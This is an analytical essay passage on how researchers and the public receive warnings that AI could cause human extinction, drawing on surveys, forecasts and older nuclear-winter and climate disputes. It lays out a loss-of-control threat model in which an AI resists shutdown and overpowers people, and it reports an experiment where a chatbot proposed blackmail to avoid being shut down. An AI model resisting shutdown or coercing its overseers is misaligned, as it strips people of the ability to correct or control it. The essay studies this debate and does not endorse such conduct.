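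Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists from several countries, recruited through an online research platform, asking them to predict how the public would respond to political posts and to give their own views of such posts. The scientists considered it more acceptable to express opinions within their own expertise than on unrelated subjects, and believed that most academics agreed. By that standard, it would be more acceptable for a climatologist to warn of rising seas than to demand nuclear disarmament.

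The scientists also expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiment had found, and many said they hesitated to share political views online. Overestimating the harm of speaking up could be another cause of the reticence that Hansen complained about. But the survey was about political opinions, and the scientists did not judge a colleague who had exaggerated a danger.

The same study included 135 journalists, who often decide which warnings the public hears. They rated Republican scientists as 33% less credible than neutral ones. The difference for Democratic scientists was 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of this imbalance probably reflects the journalists' own politics, since a large share of them were liberal and conservative journalists showed a similar bias against Democrats.

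Experts are not reliable judges of how other people will react. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than members of the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. If a climate scientist is sure that a frightening article will paralyse or rouse its readers, that prediction is probably a guess.

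Evidence of how experts react to alarming messages therefore comes mainly from reviews, letters and interviews in which they took part in the disputes. These record experts' reasons in much more detail than a survey could, but they come from people who chose to speak, and they have no comparison group. A better test would send specialists different versions of the same warning, with or without the probability of the worst case and with or without a demand for a policy. The specialists could rate the author's competence and honesty, and say whether they would sign a joint statement with the author. Comparing their answers would help show whether experts object mainly to the exaggeration or to the campaigning.

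## How machine learning researchers have received extinction warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives had signed it, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed.

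The organisers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* deliberately kept it short. They wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts to see how many others shared those concerns. One academic who had helped push for the statement told reporters that he used to be mocked for his views. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told PBS that scientists hesitated to speak because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

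The brief statement gave no probability, date or cause, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90%. It also compared how much priority the dangers deserve, not how large they are. But the organisers headlined the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Salon reported much the same. Many people therefore argued about a stronger claim than the one the experts had signed.

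### No mechanism

The Science Media Centre, a British press office that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, published reactions from ten academics at British institutions in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Because these academics chose to comment, their reactions don't show what most researchers thought. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute rejected the danger outright. At least four others accepted some version of it but disliked the emphasis on it.

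Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath objected that the signatories had not described a single scenario that could kill eight billion people, which he thought was their responsibility. He argued that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not cause extinction. He also recalled that senators had twice asked Altman to specify his worst case, and that Altman had replied only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

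Another of the ten commenters, Oscar Mendez Maldonado of the University of Surrey, unintentionally supported him. Mendez Maldonado defended the document as more realistic than the headlines because, he said, it was about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over, but the sentence mentions neither.

Other researchers had described mechanisms in detail. In Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, philosophers distinguish two. One is misuse or accident, such as an AI system helping a small group to make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, which they set out in roughly these steps:

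1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may pursue something else.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence.
3. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice the problem and try to switch the system off or change its goals, it resists.
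5. It is by then capable enough to win.

This answers Cristianini's question, but a sceptic can doubt any of the five steps. Someone who gave each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole sequence a 59% chance, while someone who gave each step 50% would arrive at 3%. Two researchers can therefore follow the same argument and reach very different conclusions.

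Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, did not think a detailed mechanism was necessary. He compared advanced AI to a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet, and thought it prudent to regard them as a threat unless someone could prove that they would be unable to wipe out humanity. This is an extreme form of Szilard's caution, and it sets a very low bar for calling something a threat, because people can rarely prove that something is impossible.

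### Distraction from present harms

Sharkey, Aitken and Oxford's Carissa Véliz all said that talk of extinction distracted from the damage AI was already doing. Sharkey pointed to inaccurate and biased systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Aitken worried that governments, which were then drafting rules for AI, might write them for imaginary systems instead of real ones.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that people should not treat present and future risks as competing concerns. He told BBC News that work on current problems could help with many later ones (*Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*).

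Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into its premises and found several unsupported. For example, critics had claimed that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Extra money could also pay for work on current problems. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully, though the reasoning about investment is sound.

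The warnings may still have caused a distraction, even though critics have not proved it. A better test would be to count the hours legislators spent on each kind of risk before and after May 2023, or to compare the bills they passed.

### Hype that helps the companies

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the AI companies were deliberately distracting people. Columbia Journalism Review quotes her tweet about "AI bros" who "scream 'Look a monster!'" so that nobody notices their data theft and energy use. Goudarzi (2023) used the same tweet in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Thomas, who took the danger seriously, also warned of "anti-competitive special pleading" by companies asking for regulation.

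Executives who sell AI systems gain if customers think those systems are immensely powerful. That is a good reason to discount Altman's signature, but it doesn't explain why professors with no company to promote also signed. Hinton had just left Google, mainly so he could criticise the industry freely. Companies could also profit from the opposite message. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, whose leaders had not signed, made the distraction argument. He was sceptical of speculative predictions and argued that current problems deserved people's full attention.

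### The comparison with nuclear war

None of the ten academics attacked the comparison with nuclear war, and Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds made it himself, citing nuclear war as an example of a danger that requires long international negotiations. But Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* reported that digital ethicists and researchers saw the comparison as hype that ignored AI's real dangers.

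The following year, an essay in the *Bulletin* raised a more specific objection. It called the analogy "misleadingly simple", according to *Today's AI Threat*, a summary by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Nuclear war suggests a sudden, total catastrophe, whereas the essay predicted that AI would disrupt many systems at once, with uncertain effects that spread from one to another. It proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey had already warned of this kind of disruption in 2023, saying that AI might replace workers and alter supply chains faster than societies could adapt.

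### Interviews before ChatGPT

Press comments over-represent people with strong opinions. Vael Gates had tried to reach more typical researchers a year earlier, interviewing 97 in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences, and the other five from recommendations.

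About three-quarters of the machine learning researchers Gates questioned said at some point that humanity would eventually build something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad, human-level abilities. Only a third of those expected it within 50 years. Gates then presented two arguments, that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Doubters said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that nobody would design a system with such incentives.

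The people who raised these technical objections had listened to an argument in private and found a step they didn't believe. They had usually not accused anyone of hype or bad faith. When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway, but there was little sign of a backlash.

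Gates and Collin Burns then tested which introductions to AI safety such researchers preferred. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates described showing a selection of texts to randomly chosen conference authors. Most texts had 28 to 30 readers each. The readers preferred technical texts that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues to philosophical ones.

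One commenter noticed that two of the unpopular texts were the most direct about existential risk, so readers may have disliked the conclusion as well as the style. The texts also differed in length and their authors' fame, and 28 readers are too few to separate these causes. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before or around the release of ChatGPT.

### What surveys of researchers found

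The largest survey came in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as quoted in Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. At least half of those asked answered 5% or less, while a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean. Researchers in either group could consider extinction unlikely and still sign the 2023 statement.

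*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the reasons behind such differences. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 professional contacts, and researchers from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science and engineering research.

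The table covers five of his statements. It gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
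| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

If 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% believed both (77 + 43 − 100). Expert backlash usually comes from people with this view, who think the danger deserves attention but that the people warning about it exaggerate.

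The differences between groups are less certain. In Field's full results, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship for people who already worried about AI.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that might escape control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research, and he suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract misstates this as the share who had heard of it.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI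 off, compared with 41% of the others.

His explanation may have cause and effect reversed, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other.

Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained why AI might be hard to control. Bill Joy, in an older essay, warned mainly about other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth passage, from a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction, served as a comparison. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not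 statistically significant. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing.

Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the average in the health experiments on frightening messages. Five minutes of reading is also much less than the conversations Gates had. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the dramatic passage put experts off much more than the others did. Some experts disliked the style, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, a criticism of the evidence that would apply equally to a calmer author.

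### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points at which optimists and pessimists disagree. Rather than survey researchers, they analyzed what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews with scientists and technology executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into its premises and compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% had conclusions that contradicted each other.

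Koçak and colleagues called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on any other. They then checked whether root disagreements were concentrated in particular kinds of premise.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

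About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Optimists answered that nobody had a credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. An earlier project, in which opposing experts debated for months, also found that they disagreed about causes and forecasts rather than values, and it brought their views only slightly closer.

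If this holds more widely, evidence could eventually settle much of the argument about extinction. But podcast guests are famous and chosen by a host, so they may not represent other researchers. People are also unlikely to accuse absent colleagues of dishonesty explicitly enough for a language model to extract the accusation as a premise, and Koçak and colleagues did not try to explain why speakers argue as they do. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but this check did not cover how the models compared the arguments.

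### Two studies of other audiences

Campaigners often cite two other studies, neither of which can show how machine learning researchers respond to warnings.

In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

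This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Nobody recorded whether participants later signed a petition or called a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, recommend talking about jobs and children instead. That may be good advice for campaigns, but no one asked whether the messages were accurate, which is the first thing a specialist would want to know.

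The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54.

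People who attend a talk with that title are not typical, the study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Of the ten people who described their knowledge as "expert level", two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If rises and falls were equally likely, two changes would both be falls a quarter of the time. The ten were rating how much they had heard about arguments for existential risk, not their experience in machine learning, so some may never have trained a model.

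Kestin and Soares's results raise doubt about Field's explanation. Before the talk, audience members who knew the arguments well gave about the same risk estimates as those who didn't.

### The warnings of 2026

Warnings now come from a wider range of people. Safety groups used to focus on persuading universities, companies and governments, but by April 2026 they were recruiting online video makers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid a YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million.

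Drew Spartz, who makes such videos, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video attracted few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, after which it reached 10 million viewers.

The Inquirer also reported, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The 2023 survey's question about extinction had no time limit, so the median answer of 5% doesn't show how many researchers think the danger is imminent.

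Other warnings came from people who build the systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote a paper with Hinton, Bengio and others. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement, but the large number of employees and the emphasis on pace were new.

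TechSpot reports that a former OpenAI employee quit Anthropic and said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Hours later, a colleague put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate is at least twice the median in the 2023 survey and covers a shorter period.

Employees are worth listening to because they may have seen systems that outside researchers have not. But they also choose to work at companies where many people already share their concerns. Resigning is a personal sacrifice, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's signature, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the probability of extinction.

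The old suspicion that extinction warnings serve AI companies has become harder to sustain. The Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump now call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. The groups also say the campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic, some of whose early investors also fund AI safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denied that campaigners were trying to help the companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many people in the movement are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

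### LeCun's answer

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known scientist who disputes the extinction warnings. According to Field, LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI safety for years, puts it at 99%. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's arguments from the podcast.

LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give engineers time to improve safety measures. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so no company or government would keep a decisive lead. If someone used AI to manipulate people, he thinks the targets' own AI assistants would be at least as capable and would block the attempt, much as a spam filter does. He sees this as the usual pattern in technology, in which people find countermeasures to each new threat.

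Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures work only when people survive the first failure. He compares keeping a superintelligent system safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because its enormously complex software would have to stay free of mistakes even as the system rewrote itself. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

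Experience can test part of LeCun's argument, which would be weaker if capabilities jumped suddenly or defensive systems kept losing to offensive ones. But Yampolskiy is worried about a failure that people could not recover from, so a long series of failures that they did recover from would not refute him.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *El País* in April 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. People who warn of extinction usually answer that a system could understand those values without acting on them. Mitchell also considered the scenario very unlikely and thought that focusing on it distracted from things that mattered now.

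## What carries over to AI risk messaging and what does not

People who warn that AI could cause extinction have faced complaints about weak evidence and hidden motives, as did the scientists who warned about nuclear winter and climate change. The table compares the AI dispute with seven older ones. The last column is a rough judgement because several of the disputes are ongoing.

| Dispute | Who warned | Who objected | Main objection | Who has proved right so far |
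|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | TTAPS, Ehrlich's group | Teller, Singer, Seitz; later Thompson and Schneider | Simple model, extreme assumptions, politics | Warners that enough soot would badly damage the climate; critics on the sharp threshold and the weak case for extinction |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Sagan, Turco | Singer, MacCracken | Smoke would stay low and wash out | Critics |
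| Regional nuclear war, since 2007 | Robock, Toon, Mills | Reisner's group at Los Alamos | Cities would not burn in firestorms | Undecided |
| "The Uninhabitable Earth", 2017 | Wallace-Wells | Mann, most Climate Feedback reviewers | Errors, missing probabilities, hopeless tone | Critics on errors and probabilities; effect on readers unproven |
| Collapse and mass death, since 2018 | Bendell, Hallam | Nicholas, Lynas, Spratt | Conclusions went beyond the sources | Critics |
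| RCP8.5 as "business as usual" | Authors of hundreds of climate papers | Hausfather, Peters, Ritchie | Worst case presented as the expected one | Critics |
| Hansen's forecasts, since 2007 | Hansen | Thorne, Mann | Untested assumptions | Hansen on the rate of warming; critics, so far, on sea level |
| Extinction from AI, since 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies | LeCun, Mitchell, Sharkey | Weak argument, distraction, hype | Too early to say |

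Critics were most often right about specific claims, such as how high smoke would rise or how many people would die, but the underlying danger was still real. Smoke did darken and cool the Gulf in 1991, and current policies still lead to almost 3°C of warming.

Even the verdict on RCP8.5 needs qualifying. Hausfather and colleagues give the new Medium scenario about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100. They also point out that the IPCC now considers any given amount of warming riskier than it did in earlier reports. A study based on RCP8.5 may therefore have assumed too much warming and too little damage per degree.

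The dispute about regional nuclear war could change after the United Nations panel reports in 2027. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes new work with advanced climate models and a growing interest in limited wars, which might not cause an irreversible nuclear winter but could escalate.

The table can't show how often accusations of alarmism are justified. It leaves out warnings that experts accepted without dispute, and no war has tested the predictions of nuclear winter.

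### What could happen and what is likely

Brian Martin thought that TTAPS and their critics were often answering different questions, one about what could happen and the other about what was likely. People who argue about AI do the same. In Scientific American, a researcher described a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team did not examine whether an AI system would try. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. They thought that even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

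Critics usually want to know how likely the danger is. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, responded to the 2023 extinction statement by asking for a conversation about "the realistic risks". The study in Scientific American could not meet that request, because the team assumed an AI system that wants to kill everyone and so learned nothing about how probable such a system is.

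This dynamic carries over to AI, but many people who warn about AI also make claims about likelihood. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. A critic who replies that extinction is merely possible does not address that estimate. TTAPS also claimed to describe the most probable effects of the wars it modelled, and many readers on both sides missed that claim.

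### Publicity before review

Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* describes Sagan telling scientists and reporters on Halloween 1983 that he wished his news were "only a ghost story". The TTAPS paper came out nearly eight weeks later, and critics held the delay against it for years.

*AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025, is a comparable case. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described how AI systems might automate AI research in 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, according to the group's post about the reaction. In July, co-author Eli Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. Most of those visitors had seen the scenario before the correction.

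Suspicion did follow, but the order of events may not have caused it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the scenario a "work of fiction", a complaint about its content. The group had also published its forecasting model with the story, so critics could start checking it immediately, while critics of TTAPS had to wait.

This dynamic probably carries over only weakly to machine learning researchers, who routinely post and read papers before peer review. They have more reason to distrust a warning they cannot check at all. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic, in which he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views. He was stating his beliefs as someone who had worked at two of those companies, and outsiders had no study to examine.

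### One forecast and a whole field

Critics of climate models were still citing Sagan's forecast for Kuwait 27 years later. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued similarly in August 2025 when he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes his reasoning in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialised.

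These observations were evidence against one company or model dominating soon, but not against every extinction warning. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon without any take-off, and several companies with equally capable systems could all lose control of them. The 2023 statement had predicted neither a take-off nor a date, and *AI 2027* had set its take-off two years in the future. Sacks was therefore blaming a whole group for a forecast that only some of them had made, and treating it as failed before its date had arrived.

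He was more careful further down. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him saying the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Thirteen months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that AI had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and hacking ability within a year.

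This dynamic clearly carries over to politics. It is less clear that researchers behave the same way, because they can more easily tell one forecaster from another. But a specialist who has never read the AI safety literature may have little to judge it by except its most famous scenario.

### When forecasters change their minds

After Thompson and Schneider predicted a milder "nuclear autumn" instead, Seitz announced that the theory of nuclear winter had collapsed. The reaction to the new climate scenarios in 2026 was similar. McSweeney and colleagues found that the *Australian*, a newspaper sceptical about climate change, accused scientists of having "quietly scrapped" their apocalyptic forecasts, although the public had been able to comment on the new scenarios before they were published.

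This happened to the *AI 2027* group in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom, and that doubts were surfacing about whether AGI was imminent. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained about a *Guardian* article with almost the same headline. Reporters had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median (the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening).

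A made-up forecast shows how much this matters:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| All later years or never | 45% | 100% |

If no later year has more than a 10% chance, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A reporter who cited the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

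Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than the headlines suggested. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and December 2030 nine months later. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode.

A critic could still point out that Kokotajlo's median went from about two and a half years away in January 2025 to almost five years away a year later. Over a longer period, though, the date mostly moved earlier. The group estimates that his median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and it had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. The environmental forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected, by contrast, kept putting catastrophe about 20 years ahead.

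The *Irish Examiner* treated the revision as a retreat but did not claim it disproved the danger, so this dynamic carries over in a milder form. The group's next update, in April 2026, was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", according to the AI Futures Project website. Forecasters who revise often may teach their readers to expect revisions, which TTAPS and the designers of RCP8.5 never did.

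### Demands attached to a warning

Sagan's support for disarmament helped officials dismiss nuclear winter. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attached a much more extreme demand to his warning in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He wanted governments to stop large AI training runs everywhere, and wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop them.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from that spring, grants Yudkowsky's logic and finds his premises at least plausible, but calls his essay "lousy communication". The blogger thought Yudkowsky had rushed readers past several steps that needed explaining, including why extinction would be worse than a nuclear war. The blogger also found the essay less persuasive because of the demand, but did not consider the warning itself suspect because of it.

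Leaving out the demand doesn't remove suspicion either. The 2023 extinction statement asked for no particular law, and critics still accused its signatories of hype and distraction. Making modest demands and saying less about extinction was also not enough to save SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay that urges people to speak bluntly, recounts its author's advice to the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. But bills fail for many reasons, and nobody can tell whether a blunter one would have done better.

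The evidence for this dynamic in AI is therefore weaker than for the others. A policy demand gives critics something extra to attack, but some critics will suspect the motives behind a warning without one.

### Estimates without a common standard

Climate Feedback's reviewers could compare Wallace-Wells's article with published ranges for warming and methane, but reviewers of an AI extinction estimate could compare it only with other people's opinions and arguments. Second Thoughts lists this among the main differences between the two problems, since thermometers can measure global warming but nothing comparable measures the risk from AI.

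The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* contrasts the split between Bengio and LeCun with the discovery of fission, after which physicists decided within months that a bomb was possible. The physicists were less united than this suggests, since Fermi and Szilard were still arguing in early 1939 about whether to take the possibility seriously. Experiments soon showed that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs, and in December 1942 Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained one. AI researchers have no comparable experiment that could settle the question of extinction.

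The published estimates are also for different events. Hinton gives AI a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as putting the chance that people lose control of AI at over 90%, but only if companies can keep releasing superintelligent systems without a regulator's approval. If there were a 20% chance of companies being able to do that, and almost no danger otherwise, Tegmark's overall figure would be about 18%, so he could agree with Hinton even though his published figure is several times higher.

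Even the same number can mean different things. Axios notes that a 10% chance of doom may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while people outside hear something like Boeing's head of safety saying the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Rabi had made a similar comparison, to pneumonia, when arguing with Fermi. Both kinds of 10% can justify precautions, but only the second is based on a record of past failures, and researchers are likely to ask which kind they are being given.

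The lack of a common standard for judging risk estimates makes backlash more likely. Anyone with a low estimate can call a higher one alarmist, and neither person can prove the other wrong. Critics who can't disprove an estimate may question the motives of the people who made it.

### Critics who reject the premise

Mann, Hausfather, Nicholas and most of the other climate critics wanted emissions cut quickly. They objected to how others described a danger they were working to reduce, whereas LeCun and Sharkey don't think there is much of a danger in the case of AI.

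This makes backlash more likely and harsher. Wallace-Wells could have satisfied many of his reviewers by correcting the errors and adding probabilities, but LeCun would still object to a perfectly careful warning. Nuclear winter is the closer precedent because many of its critics opposed the disarmament that TTAPS wanted, and the dispute became more personal than most later disputes about climate change.

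However, the contrast is smaller than the best-known critics suggest. At least a fifth of the respondents in Severin Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but that people overstated them. A more careful message might persuade some of these respondents.

### Telling people that their own work is dangerous

Unlike Hansen's critics, whose research did not cause global warming, many machine learning researchers help build the kind of system that the warnings describe, as weapons scientists did. They may hear a warning as an accusation, and sometimes as a threat. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's purported threat, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Two campaign groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, condemned violence afterwards.

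Researchers who build AI also stand to lose money, status or interesting work if governments restrict it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, adds that they can point to enormous benefits. According to the essay, the case for holding back was easier to make about oil than it is about AI because nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer.

But building a system also gives people a reason to worry about it. Szilard warned about the chain reaction and then helped to demonstrate it. Scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that even a regional nuclear war could cool the planet. Second Thoughts considers it an advantage that many people in AI admit to serious safety concerns, since few people in the fossil fuel industry did so for much of the climate movement's history. Vael Gates's interviews with conference authors revealed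 many disagreements but little sign of backlash.

Building AI therefore probably makes researchers more likely to push back when a message blames them or threatens their work, and less likely to do so when a respected colleague explains a technical problem to them. No study has compared the two kinds of message.

### The suspicion of marketing

Critics suspected Sagan of promoting disarmament, and deniers accused climate scientists of chasing grants. Unlike Sagan and the climate scientists, Anthropic has a product to sell, and Hubinger published his estimate weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people read his post as either a terrible blunder or a deliberate attempt to market the company through fear.

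Hubinger's statement would have been odd marketing, because he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control, and investors don't usually value a company more when its staff say that. Still, readers couldn't know his motives, and the company might benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems whatever he intended.

Sacks suspected the opposite. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind a $1 billion plot to turn the public against AI. So some critics think extinction warnings are meant to sell AI, and others think they are meant to stop people buying it. Both suspicions could be right about different people, but a single warning is unlikely to serve both purposes.

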